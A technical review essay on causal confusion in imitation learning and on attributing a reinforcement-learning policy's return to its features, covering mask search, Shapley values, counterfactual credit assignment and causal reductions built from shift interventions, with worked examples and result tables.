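This model has only 31 unknowns. After each rollout, the algorithm refits the weights and draws the next mask, showing latent i with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)). The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights influence the draw. All weights start at 0, so each latent at first has an even chance of being visible. Later masks are more likely to show latents that seem to help. The final mask shows the latents with positive weights and hides those with negative ones.

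### What the weights estimate

If the masks hide each latent independently, wᵢ estimates

E[R | do(Gᵢ = 1)] − E[R | do(Gᵢ = 0)],

averaged over the masks of the other latents. Like the effects that Kumar and colleagues measured, this is an average causal effect, but the intervention is different. They set a coordinate to a chosen value. Here the latent keeps whatever value the world gives it, and the experimenter decides only whether the policy may use it.

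These effects can differ greatly, as they do for the brake light. In the confused policy, forcing the light's latent to "on" makes the car brake, which could prevent a crash, so the latent's value has a large effect on the return. But the latent's weight is negative because the policy drives better without access to it.

A small weight can be just as misleading. Suppose two latents both show the pedestrian, and the return is 10 if the policy receives at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Hiding one does not change the return while the other is visible, so with even sampling each gets a weight of 5, half of what it would get alone. A policy that receives both might still respond strongly to either.

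Masking also differs from an ordinary ablation, which removes a latent from a policy that has always had it. This policy was trained with latents missing and takes the mask as input, so it can use a different strategy when a latent is masked. The weight therefore compares a strategy trained with the latent to one trained without it.

De Haan and colleagues interpret the latents selected by the best mask as the true causes of the expert's actions, but the regression only identifies latents that help the policy earn reward, which may be different. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball. If the encoder represented the ball poorly, a latent for that paddle could raise the return even if the expert had ignored the paddle.

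### Five environments

The researchers deliberately created confusion by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. They included it in the state for MountainCar and for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and displayed it as a number on the screen in three Atari games. They aimed to match the performance of a "clean" policy, trained without this information. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted held-out expert actions better than the clean one but scored lower when playing the game.

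| Environment | Inputs covered by the mask | Result of the mask search |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3 state variables | Approached the clean policy after tens of rollouts |
| Hopper | 14 state variables | Approached the clean policy after tens of rollouts |
| Pong | 30 latents | Matched the clean policy with the same encoder |
| UpNDown | 50 latents | Matched the clean policy with the same encoder |
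| Enduro | 30 latents | Improved on the confounded policy without fully matching the clean one |

In MountainCar and Hopper, the researchers confirmed that the search had selected the true causes and left out the previous action. In Pong, they replaced the latents that the search had rejected with random values and decoded the result into images. The number changed, but the ball and paddles stayed the same. When they used a random mask of the same size to choose which latents to replace, the ball and paddles changed too.

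One baseline, dropout, trained the policy with random masks and then ran it with nothing masked. It helped less than the search in MountainCar and Hopper, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. Another baseline, GAIL, trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. It needed about 1,500 rollouts to match the mask search on Hopper and never rose above chance on the Atari games.

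A variant of the method replaces the return with advice from the expert. It collects states where the policy's actions depend most on the mask, asks the expert what to do there, and scores each mask by its disagreement with the expert's answers. (As printed, the algorithm would select the mask with the most disagreement, presumably a sign error.) The variant needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels states that the policy reaches. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But the variant closed only part of the gap to the clean policy, and it failed on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

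Both versions have practical drawbacks. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) doubted that experts could easily judge what they would do in a state presented out of context, and asked whether collecting returns with an unproven policy would be safe in the real world. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither rewards nor expert queries. It chooses the mask by varying the system's starting state, and the paper proves that under certain assumptions this never hides a variable that influences the expert. The paper tests the method on two small problems, CartPole and Reacher.

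### Additive effects, separate latents and familiar masks

The linear model can choose the wrong mask when latents interact. In MountainCar, a good driver usually accelerates in the direction the car is already moving, so the previous action is a useful hint if the velocity is hidden. Suppose the returns were as follows.

| | Previous action hidden | Previous action visible |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity visible | 10 | 4 |
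| Velocity hidden | 0 | 8 |

If all four masks are equally common, the weight of the previous action is (4 + 8)/2 − (10 + 0)/2 = 1, and the weight of velocity is 3. Both are positive, so the search would show both and get a return of 4 instead of 10.

The changing sampling probabilities can correct this. If velocity is visible in a share q of the rollouts, the weight of the previous action becomes 8 − 14q, which is negative once q exceeds 4/7. The positive weight on velocity increases q, so the search may well recover. But this also means that a weight depends on which masks the search happened to try.

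The method also needs latents that separate the causes from the nuisances. If every latent contains a little of the ball and a little of the number on the screen, no mask can hide one and keep the other. De Haan and colleagues tested this by applying a fixed random rotation to the three MountainCar variables. As expected, the rotation lowered the reward, from −137 to −145 after 30 rollouts and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries, though a single rotation of three variables is a small test. For images, the method depends on the autoencoder to separate the latents, and the results of Locatello and colleagues give no guarantee that it will.

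Finally, the policy must perform well under the masks that matter. Random masks show about half the latents, and with 30 latents, fewer than one training example in 30 million shows 29 or more. The policy therefore almost never trains with only one nuisance hidden, and has to generalise from masks that show fewer latents. A low return under such a mask might be due to this lack of training rather than to the latents. The dropout baseline has the same problem because it runs with every latent visible, so its poor results on the Atari games may have little to do with causal confusion.

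### Later tests on games and a robot

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) tests a re-implementation of de Haan and colleagues' method on a much larger scale, using 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Without any rollouts to choose a mask, the random-mask policy averaged 71.7%, compared with 73.2% for plain behavioural cloning, and beat cloning in only five games. In a separate comparison on six games, searching for a mask over 100 rollouts helped only slightly. The paper's own method, OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training and uses no rollouts, averaged 105.6% across the 27 games.

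These results don't directly contradict those of 2019, because De Haan and colleagues compared policies that shared a frozen encoder, while the cloning network in the later test learned its own features from the pixels. A frozen encoder can discard information the policy needs. In the re-implementation, the policy predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the researchers also trained the encoder to predict those actions. This training carries its own risk, because the number on the screen also predicts them. Still, the later comparison is more relevant for someone who wants a policy that plays well.

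Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*. They added random masks and the same regression to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a network that outputs a sequence of robot movements at a time. In simulation, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and hand it to a second arm. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions during training, and the researchers removed them for the test.

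| Policy | Success rate without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| ACT trained with varied numbers and positions of extra cubes (best setting) | 91% |
| Masked ACT, mask chosen by search | 82% |
| Masked ACT, random mask | 48% |
| Masked ACT, everything visible | 2% |

The last row supports the worry about unfamiliar masks. The mask has 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 entries, and each random training mask shows close to half of them, so the policy was never trained on anything like a full view. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the failure, along with the amount of irrelevant data.

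The search used only 50 rollouts. Infinitely many sets of 153,600 weights fit 50 returns perfectly, so an individual weight can't be used to estimate its entry's contribution. The search found a mask that works well, but it didn't identify which entries cause the improvement. A random mask achieved more than 40% of the improvement over ordinary ACT.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the latents don't need to be disentangled. They prove that the action has a well-defined mechanism even if its inputs affect one another, provided the action doesn't cause itself. That is true, but a single latent may still mix a cause with a nuisance. Their features may have avoided this problem because they form a 15 × 20 grid over the image, so a mask can hide the areas containing the extra cubes.

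This experiment may not involve causal confusion at all, because a cube that never moves or changes colour can't be correlated with the expert's actions. The drop to 23% may simply show that ACT performs badly on unfamiliar images.

### Changing the scene instead of the mask

With a simulator, an experimenter can find out which variables a task requires without first training a policy on all of them. Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning*, do this with CREST. For a random scene, an optimiser finds controller settings that complete the task. CREST then changes one scene variable, such as a block's height or colour, and reruns the controller with the same settings. If the task now fails, the variable is relevant, and the final policy receives it as an input.

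De Haan and colleagues change which variables the policy receives, whereas CREST changes the world itself and keeps the controller settings fixed. A CREST test of the brake light would switch it on or off while the car carried out the same plan. The car would drive equally well either way, so CREST would exclude the light from the policy's inputs. This result would show that the task doesn't require the light, regardless of what a network has learned to rely on.

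In artificial problems with a known answer, CREST found every relevant variable in all 100 trials of each setting, though noise in the actions made it include some irrelevant ones. It was also tested on stacking one block on another in a scene with ten blocks, where it reduced 70 variables to five: the two horizontal coordinates of each of the two blocks, and the height of the lower one. On a real robot, a policy with all 70 inputs stacked the block in one attempt out of ten. The two policies built from CREST's selection succeeded in four and six attempts out of ten, and a reference policy that used the correct solution succeeded every time.

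Using only the selected inputs also made the policies more robust to irrelevant changes. When transferred from a simple simulator to a more realistic one without further training, the policy with all inputs succeeded in four of ten trials, and in none when the block colours were new. The better of the two CREST policies succeeded in all ten trials, and in nine of ten with new colours.

The relevant variables can differ from scene to scene, and *SCALE* (Lee, Vats and colleagues, 2023) uses this to define a skill as a way of doing a task that depends on a particular set of variables. It runs CREST separately in many scenes, groups scenes with the same relevant variables, and trains one policy per group.

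The second task was inserting a peg into a hole whose position the robot knew only roughly. Four walls surrounded the hole, and the robot could work out where it was by touching any one of them. SCALE found four skills that each used the position of a single wall, and a fifth that used none. Together, the five skills solved 96% of the test scenes, compared with 63% for a single policy that received only x₄, the most commonly selected wall coordinate.

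This gap arose because the single policy used the right variable, but its training examples did not all show the same strategy. One of SCALE's skills also used only x₄, and on its own it solved 98% of the scenes after training on 25 examples. The single policy trained on all 210, but most of those solutions relied on a different wall. In block stacking, where 80% of the examples used to train the skills had the same relevant variables, SCALE's three skills did about as well as one CREST policy (90.5% against 89.9%).

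Both methods avoid arbitrary latent coordinates by starting from physical quantities that a simulator can change one at a time. For a policy that takes only images as input, someone would first have to extract such quantities from the images.

### Causal confusion in 2025 and 2026

The evidence that causal confusion is a problem is stronger than the evidence for any single remedy. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and no one has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general alternative is to keep querying the expert, which is expensive. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and attribute the failures to covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it to unfamiliar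 observations. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) groups the work of de Haan and colleagues with studies that diagnose causal confusion but offer only heuristic or environment-specific solutions.

Most newer remedies intervene earlier, in the training data or the representation. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the policy's attention, and combining it with OREO improves on OREO alone. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains the representation that determines a robot's actions to follow the task's progress instead of the scene's appearance. As a result, performance dropped less when the camera, lighting or background changed.

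An experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows how an analysis can attribute failures to the wrong feature. A real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background accompanied the horizontal pull. The trained policy often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. A method that compared failed and successful rollouts attributed the failures to the book on top. It could not detect the effect of the background because the background was white in every test. Another method traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of white that had caused them. Rebalancing the training data accordingly raised the success rate to 84%.

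## Sharing out reward among features that act together

When latents interact, the weights in de Haan and colleagues' regression depend on which masks the search covered. The Shapley value avoids this by fixing in advance how much each combination of latents counts. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a game's proceeds among cooperating players, and researchers now use it widely to explain machine-learning models. The shares always add up to the total, but very different kinds of cooperation can produce the same shares.

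### An average over every order

Suppose the features that a policy uses become available one at a time, and we record how much the average return rises with each. The rise from one feature usually depends on which others are already there. Its Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order. Let v(C) be the average return when the policy has only the features in the set C, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

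φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the size of the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can. A party therefore makes the difference only when it joins second, which happens in a third of the orders in which the parties can join, so each party gets 1/3 of the credit.

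Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The values add up to the difference in the result between having every feature and having none. A feature that never changes the result gets 0, and two features that always make the same difference get the same value. The values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game.

### Complements and substitutes

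Consider a policy with two coordinates, z1 and z2, and three ways in which its return might depend on them.

| Coordinates present | Return if both are needed | Return if either suffices | Return if each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z2 only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 with both of its coordinates and 0 with neither. A coordinate's Shapley value is the reward it adds, averaged over joining first and joining second. If the policy needs both coordinates, each adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, for an average of 0.5. If either coordinate is enough, each adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, which also averages 0.5. If each coordinate adds 0.5 in either order, its value is again 0.5. The Shapley values are the same in all three policies, even though removing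 one coordinate would reduce the reward to 0 in the first policy and leave it unchanged in the second.

Two measurements tell the cases apart: the gain from adding z1 alone, and the loss from removing z1 when z2 is present. The Shapley value is the average of the two. The loss minus the gain is the interaction,

I = v(both) − v(z1) − v(z2) + v(neither).

The interaction term I is +1 for the complements, −1 for the substitutes and 0 when the effects simply add. An exact Shapley calculation already requires all four returns, so computing I takes no further rollouts. However, if the four averages have equal and independent errors, the standard error of I is twice that of the Shapley value, and matching the Shapley value's precision would take four times as many rollouts.

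An ablation study that removes one coordinate at a time measures only how much reward is lost with each removal, so it would show no effect in the policy where either coordinate suffices. Testing each coordinate alone would also show no effect in the policy that needs both.

With three or more features, the interaction between two of them can change sign depending on the others. In the parliament, the two large parties are complements when the small party stays out, because they need each other, and substitutes when it joins, because either one is then enough. Their interaction is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it averages 0. For a policy with four coordinates, it is safer to publish the average return for each of the 16 combinations than to summarise them.

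### Behaviour, performance and prediction

So far we have divided up the return, but much of the earlier work on explaining policies tried to explain their actions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, objected to this focus on actions. A car that steers left by 0.12 avoids an oncoming vehicle just as well as one that steers left by 0.15, so a method that selects whatever reproduces the exact action may highlight details of the image that make no difference to the reward. The same action can also affect reward differently in different games. Moving right might catch a ball in one game and hit a ball that the agent should avoid in another, but the method would give the same explanation for both because the action is the same.

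While De Haan and colleagues looked for a mask that raised the return, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to mask each image without changing the policy's reward. The reward comes from the environment, so no gradient runs from it back to the mask, and they therefore trained the masking network by reinforcement learning as well. They report that it preserved the returns and produced good attributions in Atari games and a driving simulator. Matching the reward of a single step can be too easy a test, since any mask passes when every action earns the same immediate reward. They also extended the method to rewards over several steps.

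Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, kept actions and rewards apart by computing separate Shapley values for three quantities:

- *Behaviour* is the probability that the policy takes a given action.
- *Performance* is the return that the policy earns when it has to act without some of the features. (The 2025 paper calls this the outcome.)
- *Prediction* is an estimate of the return by someone who lacks some of the features, while the policy itself still acts on all of them.

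In the 2025 paper's example, a self-driving car follows road signs that each show an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but the route to the left is equally short. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn ends the trip. Each action gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The arrow and the distance have equal Shapley values throughout.

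| Quantity explained | Value of each feature, first junction | Value of each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Performance (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction of return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign influences the turn but has no effect on the return. It also lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the car is still far away. An analyst who reported only one of these three quantities as the sign's "importance" could therefore give a positive, zero or negative number, depending on which one they chose.

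In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Every feature therefore has a prediction value of 0, even when the opponent threatens to complete a line. In that position, the performance values are highest for the opponent's two marks, which the agent has to see to block the line. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to a policy's predicted return, and Beechey and colleagues point out that the results don't measure how features affect performance.

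Their gridworlds show how a feature can have a negative value without doing harm. In one, the agent knows its x and y coordinates and should move east from state 1 and north from every other state. The table gives the return when the agent lacks some of this information in its starting state.

| Start | Both known | x only | y only | Neither | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
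| State 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| State 2 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

In state 2, y has a negative value because knowing only y makes the agent more likely to move east by mistake. But if the agent also knows x, hiding y changes nothing, so the negative value doesn't mean the policy would do better without y. When features are hidden in every state of the grid, the values are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

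Plausible explanations for such numbers are easy to invent. The 2023 paper explained why a taxi's y coordinate mattered more than its x coordinate in one task. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They warn against reading Shapley values as causal mechanisms and recommend testing any explanation separately.

### Simulating an absent feature

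A trained policy needs a value for every feature, so v(C) depends on how the experimenter handles missing ones. Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional averaging. They average the policy's action probabilities over all states that match the known features, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. In the road-sign example, a car that sees "10 miles" but no arrow must be at the first junction, so it turns right.

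Marginal averaging instead fills in the missing features from randomly chosen states, regardless of the known features. This can produce a sign that points left and shows 10 miles, a combination the car never encounters.

Even in this small example, conditional and marginal averaging divide the same total differently for the same policy. Suppose the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. At the second junction, the return under conditional averaging is 9 if the car has either feature and 4 if it has neither, so each feature gets 2.5. Under marginal averaging, a car that has only the distance receives a random arrow and its return is 4, so the arrow gets all 5 points and the distance gets 0.

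Conditional averaging thus measures the information that a feature carries, while marginal averaging measures how much the network uses the feature. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They also doubt that a neural network ever ignores an input completely. However, the marginal version better suits the question of what an input does to the policy, because it sets some inputs and draws the others independently of them, as an intervention does. Like partial dependence, though, it can give the network unfamiliar inputs.

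### From observed features to embedding coordinates

The same calculation works for an embedding if the experimenter defines what it means for a coordinate to be absent. The natural choice is to redraw the coordinate from the encoder's distribution. Since the embedding z usually stays fixed during a rollout, the experimenter should redraw the coordinate once and keep the new value to the end. To calculate performance values for a single state, by contrast, the experimenter hides a feature only in that state.

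If the encoder draws each coordinate independently within a task, conditional and marginal averaging agree for that task. When tasks are pooled, the coordinates may vary together, so the two methods can differ, and conditional averaging could credit a coordinate that the policy ignores. The simplest approach is to compute the values separately for each task.

An embedding also keeps the number of feature combinations small. Kumar and colleagues' four coordinates have only 16 combinations, while each position on a 16-square Minesweeper board has 65,536. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate v and the Shapley values for all states at once. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged in a version with 36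 features and at least 280 billion states, but exact values can't be computed at that size, so the accuracy is unknown.

The other problem is estimating how often the policy visits each state. Beechey and Şimşek call this a key challenge in continuous environments because stored experience covers them sparsely. This estimate is unnecessary for an embedding, because the encoder's distribution is already known.

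Shapley values can detect an interaction that the average causal effect misses. Consider again the policy that succeeds only when z1 and z2 have the same sign, and suppose each is independently positive half the time. The average causal effect of z1 is then 0. Now take an embedding in which both are positive. The success rate is 100% if both coordinates keep their values and 50% if the experimenter redraws one or both. Keeping a coordinate's value therefore adds nothing while the other is redrawn, but adds 50 percentage points once the other is kept. The Shapley value averages these two gains, so each coordinate gets 25 points. The average causal effect includes only the first gain, provided its baseline uses the same distribution.

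But averaging these values over embeddings brings the problem back. Each coordinate gets −25 points when the signs differ, so the overall average is 0. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour and prediction values always average to 0 over the states a policy visits. The same holds for an embedding with independent coordinates, because the average of v over all embeddings is the overall mean return, whichever coordinates the experimenter keeps. A summary should therefore average absolute values or report each embedding separately.

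Shapley values don't solve the problem of arbitrary axes, because the four conditions give no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another.

### Separating skill from luck

Shapley values can also divide the return among a policy's successive actions, which is useful when some of the return is due to chance. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, do this by rerunning a recorded episode with some of its actions replaced:

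- The algorithm picks a random set of time steps and draws new actions for them from a baseline policy.
- Wherever the state and action still match the recording, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Elsewhere it simulates new ones.
- The recorded return minus the new return is the contribution of the replaced actions. Weighting the contributions of many such sets gives each action its Shapley value.

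The main test environment, SkillLuck, has 100 steps. The first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start decides whether the agent gets a reward of similar size. No other action affects the reward.

This example has no discounting and a baseline that chooses at random between two actions. In an episode where the agent chose skill and then acted correctly, the return is 1. Replacing only the last action, or both actions, with the baseline's choice lowers the average return to 0.5. Replacing only the first lowers it to 0.75, because half the time the agent still takes the skill branch and succeeds. The Shapley values are therefore 1/8 for the first action and 3/8 for the last. On the luck branch, every action has an average credit of 0, although the first action still gets positive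 credit in a single win and negative credit in a single loss.

Li and colleagues predicted that their method would give no credit to the last action on the luck branch, and more credit to the first action on the skill branch than on the luck branch. Of the methods they compared, only theirs did both. They also used the credits as training rewards in a variant of PPO called φ-PPO, and compared φ-PPO with ten other methods over 50 random seeds. A run counted as successful if the policy chose the best action with probability above 0.9 at every decision that mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

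Without added noise, several other methods matched or beat φ-PPO. When every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did best and ordinary PPO failed. This noise gives the total return a standard deviation of over 28, while the branches differ by about half a point. Telling the branches apart by comparing average returns would take more than 25,000 episodes on each, but the total budget was 3,000.

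Reusing recorded rewards cancels much of this noise. It cancels the most for the last action, since replacing that action leaves the first 98 or so steps unchanged. Replacing the first action can send the agent down the other branch, where the algorithm has to draw new noise at every step. An action with no effect can also receive some credit in a single episode, because changing it redraws the noise in that step's reward, but this credit averages to zero over many episodes.

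The extra rollout doubled the simulation needed per episode in SkillLuck, but φ-PPO needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In a second environment, where the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, the researchers used 16 extra rollouts per episode. φ-PPO still needed fewer episodes there but did not save simulation overall.

The credits depend heavily on the baseline policy. In DoorKey, an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. With a baseline that acts at random, all 13 steps received similar credit. With a baseline that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway. During training, the baseline is the policy itself. An action that the policy always takes gets no credit, however essential it is, because redrawing it from the policy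 always gives the same action.

If a high-level policy chooses a new latent every few steps, the same method could divide the return among those choices, because they are the policy's actions. It would suit a short list of skills better than a continuous z. A redrawn continuous latent would almost never match the recorded one, and a robot's state would rarely match the recording exactly again, so most of the noise would not cancel.

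## Perturbing actions to find what a policy's success depends on

Li and colleagues replace some of a policy's recorded actions and see how much the return changes. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also intervene on actions, but they add a random amount to each one. They then learn a single variable, Z, that accounts for the resulting changes in return. The experiments on skill embeddings worked in the opposite order, starting with a latent and measuring its effect on reward.

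Z summarises a whole rollout and is not a quantity inside the policy's network, so it should not be read as an account of the network's computations. *CausalXRL* (2026) fits causal models to the recorded behaviour of trained agents and likewise presents them as "surrogates" of that behaviour, not as accounts of what the network computes.

### Shifting an action instead of setting it

A rollout is a causal model with many variables. Each action depends on the current state, and that state and action together determine the next state and the reward. Setting an action with do(action = a) cuts its link to the state. Setting every action this way would remove the policy from the rollout, so the results would describe only the environment.

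A shift intervention keeps the link. The robot executes

Aₜ + δₜ,

where Aₜ is the action the policy chooses in the state it has reached, and δₜ is a random number. The policy goes on reacting to whatever happens, including the consequences of earlier shifts. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, which introduced a linear version of the method, give another reason to prefer shifts. When an experimenter sets many variables at once, some of the interventions can mask the effects of others, whereas shifts all pass their effects on.

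*RICE* (2024) uses StateMask, which trains a network to pick the time steps at which a random action can replace the policy's own without changing the final reward. The remaining steps are the important ones. This shows when the policy's choices matter, but shifting an action in a chosen direction can also show whether more or less torque would have been better.

Because the shifts are random, comparing rollouts by their shifts avoids confounding, just as assigning a latent at random does. Comparing them by the policy's own actions would not avoid it, because if a policy pushes hardest when a rollout is going badly, strong pushes will accompany low returns even if the pushes help.

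The comparison covers only actions close to those the policy already takes. *A causal inference framework for spatial confounding* (Gilbert, Datta and colleagues, 2021) recommends shifts for studies of air pollution partly because estimating the effect of changing everyone's exposure by a fixed amount requires less varied data than estimating the outcome at every level of exposure. But the estimate may not hold for larger changes. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 10 for opening a stuck drawer, which opens only if the arm pulls with a force of at least 1.5. If the policy pulls with a force of 0.5 and the shifts never exceed 0.3, their effect on reward is 0, although a force of 2 would open the drawer every time.

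### Two maps and one requirement

The simple model has only two variables, Z and the return Y, which it relates by

Y = αZ + β + noise.

Two learned functions connect it to the full rollout:

- The state map, τ, takes the states and actions of a rollout and puts out Z.
- The shift map, ω, takes the random shifts and puts out a single number, the distance by which they should move Z.

The simple model must respond to interventions as the full one does, a property called interventional consistency. To check this, an experimenter can apply a set of shifts in the simulator, run the policy many times, and use τ to compute Z for each rollout. The experimenter then shifts Z by ω in the simple model and generates the return from the equation. Both procedures should give the same joint distribution of Z and Y.

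In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) call a summary that passes this test for every intervention an exact transformation. Their example of a summary that fails is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. No model in which total cholesterol alone affects heart disease can match both diets. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that many everyday summary variables have this problem, because the effect of changing them depends heavily on how one changes them.

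Since Z is learned, training can look for a summary that avoids the problem. Two sets of shifts with the same ω should then have the same effect on the return. An exact match is rarely possible, so Kekić and colleagues minimise the average mismatch,

L = E[KL(distribution of Z and Y from the rollouts ‖ distribution from the simple model)],

where the average is over random sets of shifts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss penalises a shift map that mispredicts how Z moves, and a state map whose Z is a poor guide to the return. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers treat the distribution from the rollouts as normal, which means that only its means, variances and covariance count.

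The two maps can look very different. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve give the example of a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, in which each variable passes on its value with added noise. The state map gives X₁ and X₂ a weight of 0 and X₃ a weight of 1, because X₃ carries everything that reaches Y. The shift map gives all three a weight of 1, because a shift in any of them reaches Y in full. A variable with no weight in the state map may therefore still be a good place to intervene.

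They also tested the linear method on a physical system with a known answer. They randomly shifted the velocities of four different masses connected by springs, and the target was the speed of the centre of mass along a diagonal. By the laws of mechanics, the springs don't affect this speed, and each shift affects it in proportion to the mass being shifted. The learned weights were proportional to the masses, and the two summary variables in this experiment corresponded to horizontal and vertical motion.

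### Flexible maps that people can still read

A linear map has one weight for each variable at each time step, so it can't represent a joint angle that works best in the middle of its range. The 2026 method replaces each weight with a curve, built from evenly spaced bell-shaped functions called Gaussian kernels:

τ(X) = Σ w exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²).

The sum runs over every variable, time step and kernel. x is the variable's value at that step, μ is the kernel's centre, σ is its width, and w is its learned weight. Each variable gets a heat map of time against value, coloured by the contribution to Z. The pendulum maps use 128 kernels per variable and time step. Each kernel's width is one sixteenth of the variable's range, or 22.5° for an angle, so finer details are blurred.

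The maps are readable because they add up separate contributions, but this also prevents them from representing interactions. For example, moving clockwise helps a pendulum that is to the left of the top and hurts one that is to the right. No sum of separate curves for position and direction can capture this pattern, and the same is true of z1 and z2 in the policy that succeeds only when they have the same sign. The shift map is also limited because its inputs include the shifts but not the states, so it can only represent the effect of a push averaged over every state the policy might be in at that step.

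The loss depends only on means, variances and covariance, so a flexible map can also reduce it in an unhelpful way, by matching these while splitting Z into several separate clusters. Kekić and colleagues discourage this with a normality term. They rescale Z to mean 0 and variance 1, then penalise the distance between its cumulative distribution and that of a standard normal variable. In tests on artificial models with three variables, the term improved the maps substantially when the shifts had a tenth of the variance of the natural noise, but made little difference when the shifts were as strong as the noise or stronger.

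### When only one summary fits

Kekić and colleagues prove that the summary is unique, apart from the scale and zero point of Z, under four conditions:

- Every variable that contributes to Z is a function of the other contributing variables, plus noise, plus its own shift. This noise is independent of the noise in the variables that make up the return.
- The noise has a probability density whose Fourier transform, which breaks it down into waves of different frequencies, is never 0.
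- Z has an effect on the return, so α is not 0.
- An exact transformation exists and holds for every possible combination of shifts.

The proof compares two state maps that both pass the consistency test. Under any set of shifts, α times the average of Z must follow the average return, so the two maps must have the same average, and their difference must average to 0 wherever the shifts move the noise. The Fourier condition ensures that this happens only if the difference is 0 everywhere, so the maps are identical. Normal noise satisfies the condition, but uniform noise doesn't. For example, if a variable is uniform over an interval of length 1, sin(2πx) averages to 0 wherever a shift moves the interval, so adding it to a state map would leave every average unchanged.

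Uniqueness is of little use if no exact summary exists, and the existence proof covers a narrower class of systems than the uniqueness proof. It requires normally distributed noise and a target that depends linearly on x − f(x), the part of each variable that the other variables don't explain. A pendulum's return doesn't meet the linearity condition, because the reward penalises the square of the angle.

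The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover the robot experiments either. It requires shifts to every variable that contributes to Z, but the researchers shifted only the actions and let Z depend on the states as well. In the linear version, too, the summary isn't unique if some of its variables are never shifted. The theorem also requires noise in every variable, but a simulated pendulum's current state and torque determine its next state exactly. No experimenter can try every shift, and Kekić and colleagues conjecture that infinitely many maps can minimise the unregularised loss when some shifts haven't been tried.

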